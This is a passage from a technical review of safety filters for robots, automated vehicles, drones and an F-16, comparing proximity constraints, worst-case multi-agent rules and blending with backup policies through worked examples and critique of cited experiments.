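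Valid bounds for the same system can differ by many orders of magnitude. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) studies controllers that update their action only at intervals, so the filter needs a margin for what happens between updates. For a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle with ten updates a second, an existing method based on Lipschitz constants gave a margin of about 10⁵⁰. A simpler formula with the same constants gave 570, a direct search for the largest possible error gave 0.69, and a condition based on the second derivative of h needed 0.13.

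All four margins guarantee safety, but with either of the two largest, the vehicle turned away from its target. It also turned away when the filter recomputed the Lipschitz constants for the states reachable before the next update, so using local constants does not always prevent excessive caution. When the vehicle had to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide, it got through only with the filters based on the second derivative.

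In the example with four agents, if the designer's estimate of L_h·L_f is ten times too large, each agent has a radius of 10/40 = 0.25 when all are at the centre, although the ends are at least 20 steps away at full input. From there, an agent can then get no farther than 20/(40 + 9), or about 0.41, a fifth of the way to the end.

### A ceiling on the radius

More space does not necessarily make up for a poor constant. Since h = ξ − V never exceeds ξ, its next value under the backup policy can't either, so the margin Δ is at most (1 − α)·ξ − ε, however good the backup policy is. This puts a ceiling on the radius:

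[(1 − α)·ξ − ε] / (M·L_h·L_f).

In the example, h is at most 2, so the ceiling is 10 for one agent with exact constants and 0.25 for four agents with the tenfold overestimate. If the ends moved from ±2 to ±200 while h still leveled off at 2, the four agents would still have to stay within 0.25 of their backup actions, even though the ends would be 2,000 steps away. A barrier function built from costs can level off like this because the expected future cost may be close to zero everywhere except near the ends.

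The ceiling depends on the ratio ξ/L_h, which is the distance over which h would drop from its highest possible value to zero if it always fell at its steepest rate. The proximity constraint limits actions as if the border of the certified set were never farther away than that. Multiplying all costs by ten would not raise the ceiling if the designer also scaled ε, because ξ and L_h would both grow tenfold.

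The ceiling is therefore lowest when h is flat in the interior and steep at the edge. But where h is flat, actions hardly affect it, and a Lipschitz constant calculated for nearby states would be very small. Using such local constants could raise the ceiling in the interior far above any input the agents can choose.

The simulations by Lederer and colleagues used the same hand-tuned radius of 0.05 in every state, so an agent gained no freedom by moving away from the boundary. In their simulation of two robots attached to a shared mass, a deviation of 0.05 changes a robot's velocity by only 0.025 per step, while its position may range from −2 to 2.

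### Distance ignores direction

Suppose the single agent from the first example moves in a plane, with walls at x = −2 and x = 2. A second input u₂, also between −1 and 1, moves it parallel to the walls, and every position along that direction is safe. The backup action is now (−x/2, 0), and the radius is still 4.5·h + 1.

At the wall x = 2, the barrier condition requires only that u₁, the input perpendicular to the wall, is not positive, so the agent may move along the wall at any speed. The proximity constraint allows only inputs within a distance of 1 from (−1, 0). The only such input with u₁ = 0 is (0, 0), so the agent can't move straight along the wall. To use a sideways input of 0.6, it must also back away with an input of at least 0.2, and to move sideways at full speed, it must back away at full speed.

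A better estimate would not change this, because the constants are already exact and any larger circle would include inputs that push the agent through the wall. The circle contains 79% of the inputs that the barrier condition allows at the wall, but the other 21% includes all movement straight along the wall. With five harmless inputs instead of one, only 8% of the allowed inputs remain, because a ball fills less of a box as the number of dimensions grows.

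A single agent has this problem only close to the wall. Full sideways motion with u₁ = 0 is possible again about 0.09 away. But if four agents share the margin, the outermost one must be about 0.8 from the wall, or eight steps, before it can move this way. A filter that ignores direction can therefore restrict an agent far from danger when something else, such as a shared margin, has already made the radius small.

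Filters that use the barrier condition directly don't have this problem. *PoSafeNet* (2026) explains that when a system's rate of change depends linearly on the input, the condition allows every input on one side of a flat boundary, however far that input is from the backup action. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same geometry in a controller that first cancels the system's drift towards the constraints, then learns only the "tangent" part of the action. This works as long as the system usually has no more active constraints than independent inputs.

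A designer could also keep the proximity constraint but measure distance differently. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) replaces straight-line distance with a weighted distance that counts a deviation more heavily the more it would reduce long-term reward. The weights are used only to choose among actions that are already admissible, so the filter allows no additional actions. To loosen the proximity constraint, the weights would have to reflect a deviation's effect on h and be part of the constraint itself.

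At the straight wall, this would give u₂ a weight of zero and allow everything that the barrier condition allows. But in a round room of radius 2, an agent at the wall that moves 0.1 along the tangent ends up 0.0025 outside the room, so the designer would need a certified bound on such effects for every direction given a low weight.

### A filter that measures the distance to the boundary

*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) also uses Lipschitz constants, but compares them with the actual distance to the boundary. The method uses model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions that satisfies all constraints and applies only the first. During training, this controller calculates a range of safe actions for many combinations of states and disturbances. A reinforcement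 learning algorithm then learns to choose actions within these ranges, and the system stores transitions whose next state it has verified as safe.

When the controller later meets a new state x, it looks up similar stored states and averages their actions, giving closer states more weight. The filter then checks whether this averaged action u could lead to a next state too far from the verified ones. For a stored state x̄ with action ū, and for each component i of the state, such as a position or a speed, the check is

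(1 + T·Lₓ)·|xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| + T·L_u·‖u − ū‖ ≤ distance of the stored next state from the boundary in component i.

T is the length of a step, and Lₓ and L_u bound how strongly the system's rate of change responds to differences in state and input. If the check fails for any component or any of the selected stored states, the controller applies a conservative default action or retrains on the current state.

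In the one-dimensional example, suppose the system has stored the transition from x = 0 with u = 0. The next state is 2 away from either end and T·L_u is 0.1, so the check accepts deviations of up to 20. If the constant is overestimated tenfold, the check still accepts deviations of up to 2, which is more than the largest input. If the ends were at ±200, the limit would be 200 even with the overestimate. Using the real distance to the boundary removes the ceiling on deviations and makes an overestimated constant much less harmful in the interior.

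This extra freedom comes partly from a weaker requirement, since the check covers only the next state. A car that can no longer stop before the wall could pass it, unless the designer has already excluded such states from the set the filter treats as safe.

Kostelac and colleagues also recompute their Lipschitz constants at each step for the current state, so a steep region elsewhere doesn't restrict the agent's actions. But they estimate each constant by changing the state very slightly and measuring the effect, which doesn't guarantee an upper bound for larger changes. They add that estimating local constants introduces some conservatism. Their system has only one controller, so it doesn't have to share the margin. If several agents used this check without knowing each other's actions, each would have to leave part of the margin for the others.

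The filter still ignores the direction of a deviation, because it measures the difference between actions as a single distance even though it checks each component of the state separately. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the agent is at the wall and the stored action is (−1, 0). The stored next state is 0.1 from the wall, so the check accepts deviations of up to 1. The accepted actions form the same circle as before, so the agent still can't move straight along the wall.

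Kostelac and colleagues tested the whole controller on a simulated flexible aircraft wing in turbulence. Over 1,000 runs, the wing's largest vertical displacement averaged 6.9 mm, compared with 8.0 mm for model predictive control alone and 8.1 mm for reinforcement learning alone. They measured how well the controllers rejected disturbances and how smooth their actions were, so the results don't show how many safe actions the filter blocked.

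### What better estimates cannot remove

In the examples, nearly all the restriction far from danger comes from loose estimates. With exact constants, the four agents at the centre have a radius of 2.5 instead of 0.25, and every input is allowed. When one agent is at its end, the agent at the centre regains all of its inputs if the filter accounts exactly for how the agents jointly affect h. The ceiling comes from building h from costs, but it only matters in the interior if the designer also uses a constant that is too large for the states there.

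Any limit based on unweighted distance also restricts movement in harmless directions, because it allows the same distance from the backup action in every direction, and that distance must be safe even in the most dangerous one. With exact constants and a single agent, this happens mainly near the boundary.

Some sharing is also unavoidable when the agents' effects do add up. Suppose four robots push the same load, and each unit of input from any of them moves it by 0.1. If every robot deviates from its backup action in the same direction, the load moves four times as far as if only one did, so robots that don't know each other's choices must divide the margin. With 40 robots, each would have a radius of only 0.25 even with the load at the centre of the range from −2 to 2. But even the centre is not far from danger for that group, because 40 robots pushing together at full input could move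 the load by 4 in a single step.

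## When should a filter use the limit, and when another rule?

Lederer and colleagues use the proximity constraint only as a fallback. Each agent first tries a worst-case rule, which accounts for anything the other agents might do. The agent stays close to its backup action only if that rule leaves it no admissible action.

### The worst-case rule

For each action it considers, the agent searches for the combination of the other agents' actions that would make the pessimistic average of h at the next step as low as possible. The action is admissible if the group meets the safety condition even then:

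minimum over the others' actions of −R_β[−h(next state)] ≥ α·h(x) + ε.

The agent applies the admissible action nearest to its nominal action. The rule is therefore a closest-action filter with a pessimistic assumption about the other agents, and it needs no Lipschitz constants.

If one agent can meet the safety condition in the worst case, the whole group meets it, because the minimum covers every combination of actions the others could choose. This holds whether the others follow their nominal policies, brake or malfunction, but only if the agent knows the limits of their actions. If another robot can push harder than the agent assumed, the search did not include the real worst case.

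Near the boundary, the rule may have no solution. In the earlier example, four agents move along a line between −2 and 2, full input moves an agent by 0.1 per step, and h is the outermost agent's distance from the nearer end. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0, if h is 0.15 now, it must be at least 0.075 after the next step. But if the outermost agent moves outward at full input, h falls to 0.05. An agent at the centre cannot prevent that, so its worst-case rule has no solution.

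If all four agents are at least 0.2 from both ends, the rule has a solution for each and allows every input. Under the proximity constraint, an agent that started nearer the centre could never get past 1.54.

### Switching between the two rules

In the combined filter, each agent uses its worst-case rule if that rule has a solution. Otherwise, it applies the action within its proximity radius that is nearest to its nominal action. The agents don't communicate which rule they are using.

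Lederer and colleagues proved that this filter always has an action to apply inside the certified set and keeps the K-step guarantee. If at least one agent finds a worst-case solution, that agent's action is enough to meet the safety condition. If none does, every agent stays within its proximity radius, where an action always exists and the proof for the proximity constraint applies.

The proof assumes that each agent judges correctly whether it has a worst-case solution. If an agent misses a solution, it does no harm, because it stays within its radius. But if its search overlooks the other agents' most dangerous actions, it may accept a solution that doesn't work. It can then leave its radius while the others rely on it to stay inside, and neither half of the proof applies.

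Which rule is more permissive depends on how the agents affect each other. Suppose the four robots push a single load instead of moving separately, and each unit of input from any robot moves the load by 0.1. Each robot must now allow for the other three pushing outward together. The table gives the largest outward input that each rule allows. In the columns for separate agents, one agent is at the given position and the other three are at the centre.

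| Position | Separate agents, worst-case | Separate agents, proximity | Shared load, worst-case | Shared load, proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1.6 | 1 | −0.10 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 1 | −0.43 | no solution | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −0.75 | no solution | 0 |

Negative numbers mean that the agent must move or push inward. The worst-case rule is much better for the separate agents, because none of them can push another towards an end. The proximity constraint is better for the shared load, because it relies on every robot limiting its push. The worst-case rule instead requires each robot to be ready to counteract all the others by itself. With twelve robots, the worst-case rule has no solution even when the load is at the centre, but the proximity constraint still allows each robot inputs of up to 0.83 in either direction.

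The switching rule doesn't take this into account. With the load at 1.4, the worst-case rule has a solution, so the robots must use that rule and cannot push outward at all, although the proximity constraint would allow 0.75.

The proof would support a less cautious filter, in which each agent computes both its worst-case action and an action within its radius, then applies whichever is closer to its nominal action. The group is safe if any agent chooses its worst-case action, and otherwise all agents are within their radii.

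Since one success is enough, the agents could also agree in advance on which of them must provide it. Suppose one of the separate agents is at x = 2 and the other three are at the centre. The agent at x = 2 has a worst-case solution and can use any input that doesn't take it farther out. The other three have none, so the switching rule limits them to inputs between −0.25 and 0.25. If all four shared an ordered list, and the first agent on it that had a worst-case solution had to apply it, the others could safely use any input. They would have to agree on who has a solution, which is difficult if each agent estimates this from its own random samples.

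### Two robots pulling a mass

Lederer and colleagues tested the switching filter in two simulations. They trained the nominal and backup policies by reinforcement learning, then trained a neural network on simulated runs of the backup policy to predict the expected future cost V. They set α = 0.1, ε = 0 and the proximity radius to 0.05, and estimated each pessimistic average from five random samples.

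In the first simulation, springs connect two robots to a mass that has no motor. The spring strength varies randomly from run to run. The task is to bring the robots and the mass to position 1.75 while keeping all three between −2 and 2. The mass's position error counts ten times as much as a robot's, so the nominal policy makes the robots overshoot to pull the mass along, and they often exceed the position limit.

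With β = 1 and ξ = 5, the filter slowed the robots and kept them within the limit with high probability over 20 runs. The worst-case rule usually had a solution, and the exceptions occurred mainly when a robot came close to the limit. The proximity constraint was therefore active mostly when there was reason for caution.

Lederer and colleagues also ran a centralised filter, which chooses both robots' actions together and so doesn't have to guess what either will do. The two filters had very similar rewards and numbers of violations across a range of thresholds ξ. Both earned less reward when the threshold was low and allowed more violations as it rose. The lack of coordination made little difference here, but the setting suits the worst-case rule because each robot has only one other robot to anticipate, and within one step that robot's input changes only its own velocity.

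### Two to four robots avoiding each other

In the second simulation, two to four robots on a line all try to reach the same point while staying at least 0.2 apart. Lederer and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs with random starting positions. For every group size, violations became rarer as β increased. The tracking error hardly changed with β for two or three robots, but it grew for four.

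Larger groups of robots had more violations. Lederer and colleagues attribute this to random starts being more likely to lead to a violation with more robots, and to the task becoming much harder from three robots to four.

The task limits how well any filter can do. The robots can't all be at the target without colliding, and even at the tightest permitted spacing, their mean squared distance from the target is five times as large for four robots as for two. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also shifts each robot's position at every step. For two robots 0.4 apart, this noise alone would bring them too close in about 8% of steps. The violation counts are useful for comparing values of β, but they are a poor guide to how safe the filter would be in a system with less noise.

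### What the experiments leave unproved

Both simulations used a fixed radius of 0.05, so neither tested the formula for it. The proof covers this value only if the backup policy has enough margin at the border of the certified set. For the two robots and the mass, the formula requires ε̄ to be at least 0.05·L_h, but Lederer and colleagues do not report ε̄ or L_h. They started the parameters at the theoretical minimum and raised them until the filter performed acceptably.

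The results also do not test the K-step bound, which gives no guarantee after the first step when ε = 0. For runs longer than one step, the formula does not predict that violations decline as β rises, although Lederer and colleagues write that this decline validates the guarantee's behaviour. The simulations support the more general idea that a filter causes fewer bad outcomes when it gives them more weight.

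At β = 1 and ξ = 5, the guarantee would have been weak even with a positive ε. With α = 0, which allows the largest possible ε, the failure bound would be 49% over 100 steps and 97% over 500. Even these bounds would require the backup policy to reduce the expected future cost to zero at every step.

The threshold ξ = 5 raises a separate problem because the theorem assumes that every state with V(x) ≤ ξ is safe. In the journal article on single-agent filters, Lederer and colleagues give a threshold that always satisfies this assumption, equal to the minimum cost ĉ of an unsafe state plus γ times the lowest value of V. In the simulation with the mass, a single robot exactly at the limit has a cost of about 1/6 per step, and the lowest V is probably close to zero, so this threshold would be far below 5.

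A higher threshold such as ξ = 5 can still be valid, but only if V is above 5 in every unsafe state. With the other robot and the mass at the centre, a robot at rest just outside the limit could get 0.15 inside within three steps by applying an inward input of 1, at a total cost of about 0.4. If the backup policy is that good, V is about 0.4 there and h is about 4.6, so the filter would treat a state that already violates the limit as safe by a wide margin. The condition on V therefore probably fails at ξ = 5, which would also help explain why violations increased with the threshold.

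Five samples are also very few for estimating a pessimistic average. In the earlier example, h is 5 with 99% probability and −5 with 1%. At β = 1 the true pessimistic average is −0.40, but five samples miss the bad outcome 95% of the time and give an estimate of 5. Overestimates are the dangerous errors for the switching rule, because they lead the agent to accept a worst-case solution it should have rejected.

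The number of runs is small too. Even if none of 20 runs had included a violation, the probability of a violation could still be as high as 14% per run at the 95% confidence level. With ten runs, it could be as high as 26%.

The simulations are good evidence that two agents can do nearly as well with the switching filter as with a centralised one, and that the worst-case rule usually has a solution when the agents are loosely coupled. They don't show how likely the filter is to fail.

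### Larger groups

Searching for the worst case quickly becomes impractical as the group grows. If an agent considers ten possible actions for each of the others, it must check 1,000 combinations in a group of four and a billion in a group of ten, for each of its own candidate actions. Each check also requires several random samples and an evaluation of the neural network. A cleverer search can reduce the work, but it may miss the worst combination. Lederer and colleagues say that their filter is generally limited to small groups for this reason, and because every agent must know the state of the whole group.

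Filters that divide each safety constraint between robots avoid the search, but they need another way to handle constraints that have no solution. When no division gives every robot an admissible action, the method of Sah and Keshavan chooses the inputs that minimize the worst shortfall and identifies which interactions caused the conflict. In 94% of 52 such events, relaxing an identified interaction restored a solution. Identifying these interactions helps a designer, but a robot that applies the least bad action loses its safety guarantee, unlike an agent that falls back on the proximity constraint.

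*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) shows how a limit on deviations from a backup policy can work for larger groups without a worst-case search. The backup policy brakes each vehicle to a standstill while steering it along its lane. Every vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, so any two vehicles can calculate where both would be at each moment if they braked now.

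From these predictions, the pair calculates a budget in metres for each future moment:

budget = gap − required clearance − (1 − λ)·B.

The gap is the distance between the two braking vehicles at that moment. B is the smallest value of the gap minus the clearance during the manoeuvre, and λ is the largest fraction of B that the vehicles may use up in one step. A vehicle may choose any action that, followed by braking, brings it closer to the other vehicle by no more than its share of the budget.

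Suppose λ is 0.2 and two braking vehicles would have 10 m to spare at their closest and 30 m at another moment. The budget is then 2 m at the closest point and 22 m at the other moment. It grows with the spare distance, with no ceiling and no need for a Lipschitz constant. The filter also counts only deviations toward the other vehicle, so it doesn't limit how far a vehicle can move away.

The vehicle that is approaching the other gets a larger share of the budget. For example, when one car follows another with 20 m between their centres, the rear car gets 84%. Each vehicle ignores any other that it could not reach before both had stopped, so its workload depends on nearby traffic and not on the size of the whole group.

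Xu and colleagues tested the filter on learned driving policies that were unsafe on their own, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection. It prevented all collisions, while earlier filters allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or fell back to full braking far more often. In a simulation based on recorded traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

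The filter still rejects some safe combinations of actions, because one vehicle can't use a share that the other leaves unused. Its guarantee also assumes that the model of the vehicles' motion is exact and that no messages are delayed or lost. Xu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that budgets of this kind would be as permissive if the vehicles predicted each other's braking less precisely. Lederer and colleagues, by contrast, designed their filter for noise and uncertain dynamics.

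## What does gradual blending with the backup policy change?

The proximity constraint limits how far the applied action may be from the backup action, whatever the controller proposes. A blending filter instead applies a weighted average of the two:

applied action = s · nominal action + (1 − s) · backup action.

The *nominal share* s depends on the state. It is zero at the edge of the certified set, where the backup policy has full control, and rises towards one deep inside the set. Control theorists call the rule that sets s a blending function or regulation function.

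Subtracting the backup action from both sides gives the distance between the applied action and the backup action:

‖applied − backup‖ = s · ‖nominal − backup‖.

The limit is therefore relative, because the filter lets through a fraction s of the controller's deviation from the backup policy. Suppose s is 63% for the car moving at 6 m/s with 2 m to spare. If the controller proposes to coast, which differs from full braking by 5 m/s², the car brakes at 1.8 m/s². If it proposes to accelerate at 5 m/s², the car still speeds up at 1.3 m/s². The proximity filter with a radius of 1 m/s² would brake at 4 m/s² in both cases. But if the controller proposes to brake at 4.5 m/s², the proximity filter leaves that unchanged, while the blend raises it to 4.7 m/s².

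Papers define λ in opposite ways. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) uses λ for the human operator's share of control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the backup policy's share, so λ = 1 means that the pilot has no control.

### The exponential weighting

Both the drone filter and the later filter for a fighter jet build on the same formula for the nominal share:

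s = 1 − exp(−κ·h) where h is positive, and s = 0 elsewhere.

The tuning constant κ sets how quickly the operator gains control with distance from the edge. (Both papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with the aversion to risk in the earlier sections.) If h is a spare distance in metres, two values of κ give these shares:

| Spare distance h (m) | Operator's share, κ = 0.5 | Operator's share, κ = 2 |
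|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 4 | 86% | 99.97% |

A smaller κ makes the filter act earlier and leaves more room unused. Suppose the car starts 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s and its controller always proposes to coast. The spare distance shrinks at s times the car's speed, so it shrinks more slowly as the car approaches the edge of the certified set. The car stops 0.32 m from the wall with κ = 0.5 and less than a millimetre away with κ = 2.

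### Why full backup at the edge is enough

A blended system cannot leave the certified set. Its state changes continuously, so to leave, h would have to pass through zero and then stay negative for some time. During that time s would be zero, so the system would follow the backup policy alone, starting from a state in the certified set, and the backup policy never leaves that set. The share must also change smoothly with the state, so that the action doesn't jump and the system's motion is well defined.

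The argument holds for any action the controller proposes, and it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. It also extends to groups of robots. If all robots know the joint state and use the same s, their joint action is also a blend, and at the edge they all apply their backup actions. No robot needs to know what the others propose.

However, the proof assumes no noise and a filter that acts continuously. A filter that acts in steps can overshoot the edge before the backup policy has taken over. The car is safe if κ times the distance it travels in one step is at most 1, so at 6 m/s and ten steps a second, κ can be as high as 1.67. With κ = 2, the car ends up 0.7 mm outside the certified set and touches the wall at just under 0.1 m/s.

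For a group of M agents acting in steps, the Lipschitz constants return as a limit on κ. If no agent requests a deviation larger than D, and the backup policy achieves h(next state) ≥ ᾱ·h, the group stays in the certified set as long as

κ ≤ ᾱ / (M·L_h·L_f·D).

With large groups and loose constants, the designer must therefore choose a small κ, which extends the backup policy's influence further inward. But the agents' freedom, unlike the radius of the proximity constraint, still approaches its full extent if h can grow large enough.

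### Tests on a racing drone

Singletary, Swann and colleagues used blending to keep hand-flown racing drones inside a virtual box, or *geofence*. The backup policy brakes the drone to a hover. The filter runs 400 times a second on a small onboard microcontroller, and each calculation takes about 350 microseconds.

A fast drone needs to start braking far from the boundary, but a weighting that allows for this would be too cautious for a slow one. Singletary and colleagues therefore divide h by the drone's speed towards the boundary, so the operator's share depends roughly on the time left before the drone reaches the boundary instead of the distance.

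In one test, the pilot flew at 104 km/h towards a boundary and tried to push through it. The drone began to brake 15 m away and came no closer than 1.7 m, which required an average deceleration of about 3.2 g. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands with the drone at a height of 70 m, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h and stopped 1.8 m above the ground, 1.3 m above the lower boundary of the box. In each of four further flights, the pilot approached a boundary two to four times, and the drone never crossed it. The operator's share never fell to zero in these flights.

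The unused margins are hard to predict from simulation. In the simulated horizontal test, the drone stopped 0.12 m from the boundary, although the real pilot's commands differed from the simulated ones.

### Tests on an F-16

The fighter jet tests took place in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that can fly with experimental control software. The filter, called Guardrails, supervised a human pilot in fourteen test scenarios over five flights. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter.

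The limits, which the scenarios tested separately and in combination, were:

- a load factor, the g-force on the pilot, between 0.2 and 4 g;
- an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet;
- a geofence that the aircraft must not cross.

The pilot deliberately tried to make the filter fail. In the geofence test, the filter turned the jet parallel to the fence, and the pilot then commanded hard rolls towards it for about 25 seconds. The backup policy had almost full control during this time and held the jet on course. In another scenario, the pilot flew away from the fence, regained control, and turned back for a second attempt while descending towards the altitude floor. One test lasted ten minutes and included several such attempts. Singletary and colleagues report success in all fourteen scenarios.

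The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter enforced these limits by capping the commanded load factor instead of blending, and the aircraft's response overshot the command. A margin on the cap or a more detailed model of the response could prevent this. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and geofence limits. When the pilot steered away from the altitude limits, the backup policy's share of the blend quickly fell.

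Singletary and colleagues list several limitations. The filter became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and the jet bounced mildly up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which the limits didn't cover. The guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the jet as a point mass and ignores wind. The only pilot feedback the article mentions is comments on how the backup manoeuvre felt, which helped to tune it.

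The flights show that blending can keep a real jet within limits even when a determined pilot is trying to exceed them. They cannot establish a low failure rate, since a filter that failed one scenario in ten would still pass fourteen in a row 23% of the time. They also included no other filter for comparison, so they do not show how much of the early activation came from blending and how much from the backup turn.

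### Influence that reaches inward

With the exponential weighting, the backup policy's share never falls to zero. At κ = 0.5, it is 1% when the car has 9.2 m to spare. The filter therefore changes the action wherever the two policies disagree, so the filter-inactive set contains none of those states. Judged by the size of that set, blending would look like the most intrusive filter, although its changes deep inside the certified set are tiny. A weighting that ramps up from zero avoids this problem. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) describes one for controlling an object's orientation, in which the backup share is zero deep inside the certified set and rises to one at its boundary.

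Blending does restrict actions near the edge. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a weighting that must be correct in every state may bring in the backup policy earlier than strictly necessary.

The weighting also depends only on the state, so it weakens harmless proposed actions as much as dangerous ones. At a boundary, an operator could not even command the drone to retreat, so its backup policy moves it away from a nearby boundary instead of just stopping it.

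Blending also slows movement along the boundary. In the earlier example of an agent between two walls, a single agent under the proximity constraint can move sideways at full speed once it is about 0.09 from the wall. At that distance, a blend with κ = 2 lets through only 16% of its sideways motion. The blend doesn't let through 90% until the agent is 1.15 from the wall, more than halfway to the centre. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge in the drone paper that a closest-action filter allows faster movement along the edge. They consider this unimportant for a geofence but important for avoiding collisions in a race.

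### Oscillation and cancellation

A blend can also swing back and forth near the boundary, as van Wijk, Daş and colleagues found in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025). They simulated an object moving on a line. The nominal policy always accelerates it at 1 unit towards the boundary, and the backup policy accelerates it at 1 unit away.

The two accelerations cancel where each has half the share. If the object moves a small distance z beyond that point, the backup share grows and the combined acceleration is about −κ·z. The object then behaves like a spring with almost no damping and keeps swinging with a period of about 2π/√κ.

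Singletary and colleagues attribute the F-16's bouncing to the same cause. They could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup policy more weight or making its manoeuvre more forceful, but they preferred to leave the pilot more control.

Blending can also oscillate less than other filters. In the drone team's simulation of an inverted pendulum, a closest-action filter began to oscillate when they tuned it to approach the boundary quickly, and the blend did not. The team attributes this to numerical instability in the optimisation that the closest-action filter solves. This is compatible with the earlier result, where the oscillation came from the competing policies.

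The average of two safe actions may also be unsafe. If the nominal policy steers left around a pillar and the backup policy steers right, an equal blend steers straight at it. In continuous time the proof still holds, because the backup policy takes over completely before a collision becomes unavoidable. But the robot may slow down or get stuck in front of the pillar, even though either policy alone would have taken it past. Jäger and colleagues list such cancellation and unintended resting points among the reasons blends are hard to certify.

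In some systems the average isn't a possible action, such as half power for a thruster that can only be off or at full power. A backup policy that changes abruptly is also a problem, because the proof requires it to vary smoothly. If the F-16's filter chose the shorter turn again at every moment, the commanded direction would jump between left and right where both turns are equally long.

### Using as little of the backup action as possible

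To prevent the oscillation, van Wijk and colleagues replace the fixed weighting with the smallest backup share that satisfies the barrier condition. The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks the condition at a series of moments along it. With μ for the backup share, the condition at moment i takes the form

aᵢ + bᵢ·μ ≥ 0.

Here aᵢ is the slack that the nominal action would leave, and it is negative if that action would violate the condition. Slack changes by bᵢ when the backup action fully replaces the nominal action. The condition is linear in μ because the method assumes the system's rate of change depends linearly on the action.

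The smallest admissible share has a simple formula:

μ = the largest value of −aᵢ/bᵢ among the moments with bᵢ > 0, or zero if that is negative.

Each condition with a positive bᵢ sets a minimum for μ, and the formula takes the highest of these minimums. A condition with a negative bᵢ becomes harder to meet as μ grows, but it still holds at μ = 1 because the backup action satisfies every condition. It therefore holds at any smaller μ too.

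For the car at 6 m/s, suppose h may fall at a rate of at most 2h per second, and consider only the condition at the present moment. With 2 m to spare, h may fall at up to 4 m/s. Coasting would lower it at 6 m/s, which is 2 m/s too fast, so a = −2. Full braking would keep h constant, a difference of 6 m/s from coasting, so b = 6. The backup share is 2/6, or one third, and the car brakes at 1.7 m/s². With 3 m or more to spare, the share is exactly zero and the filter leaves coasting unchanged.

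The backup share now depends on the proposed action as well as the state. An agent at a wall can therefore move straight along it or away from it without interference. But the filter can only choose actions on the line between the proposed action and the backup action. Suppose the agent at the wall proposes (0.5, 1), moving into the wall at half speed and along it at full speed, and the backup action is (−1, 0). Cancelling the motion into the wall takes a backup share of one third, which also removes a third of the motion along the wall. A closest-action filter would remove only the motion into the wall.

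Gradual blending's advantage over the closest-action filter is speed. The table shows how many differential equations each filter must solve per update for an aircraft model with eight state variables, and how each handles the proposed action at the wall.

| Filter | Equations per update | Optimisation during operation | Action applied at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential blend | 8 | No | (−1, 0) |
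| Smallest backup share | 24 | No | (0, 0.67) |
| Closest-action | 72 | Yes | (0, 1) |

With n state variables, the numbers are n, 3n and n² + n. The closest-action filter has n² + n because it has to calculate how a change in each state variable would affect the whole backup manoeuvre. The smallest-share filter has 3n because it needs this calculation only for the two directions in which the nominal and backup actions would move the system.

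Van Wijk and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft flying at 200 m/s towards a target far behind a geofence. The exponential blend kept the aircraft from crossing the fence, but its shares switched back and forth, which made the aircraft roll from side to side. With the smallest backup share, the aircraft glided smoothly along the fence, as it did with the closest-action filter. The method has not yet been tested on a real aircraft. Giving each component of the action its own weight would make the filter more permissive, but the simple formula would no longer work and the filter would again have to solve an optimisation problem.

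### Blending while a policy is still learning

When a switching filter replaces a proposed action with the backup action, the result no longer depends on the proposal, so a reinforcement learning algorithm gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with AutoSafe, which gradually blends the proposal with the backup action. Except at the edge, the proposal always affects the applied action, so the algorithm can trace how a change in the policy would change the outcome.

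Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. A learner explores by adding noise to its actions, and blending multiplies the variance of this noise by (1 − λ)², where λ is the backup policy's share of the blend. At λ = 0.5, a quarter of the variance remains.

Cao and colleagues first derive an ideal share for the backup action, assuming that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions. This share is the nominal action's shortfall, including an allowance for noise, divided by the improvement that the backup action offers. If the nominal margin is −0.2 and the backup margin is 0.6, the ideal share is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Van Wijk and colleagues use the same ratio, −a/b, in their method.

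Because the noise allowance is hard to estimate during learning, AutoSafe uses a fixed family of curves instead:

λ = (exp(p·(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

The margin m is 1 deep inside the certified set and 0 at its edge, and p sets how sharply the backup share rises as m falls. At m = 0.1, the backup share is 85% for p = 1 but only 8% for p = 25. The learning algorithm chooses p within this range to increase its reward, so it partly controls how early the filter intervenes. At the edge, the backup share is 100% for any p.

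In a cart-pole experiment, where a cart has to balance a pole, the backup policy steered the cart to the centre while the task required a position up to 0.2 m away. When these two goals conflicted, a switching filter's interventions stopped decreasing in frequency after about 20,000 steps. With AutoSafe, the backup policy's share kept falling as the task policy learned.

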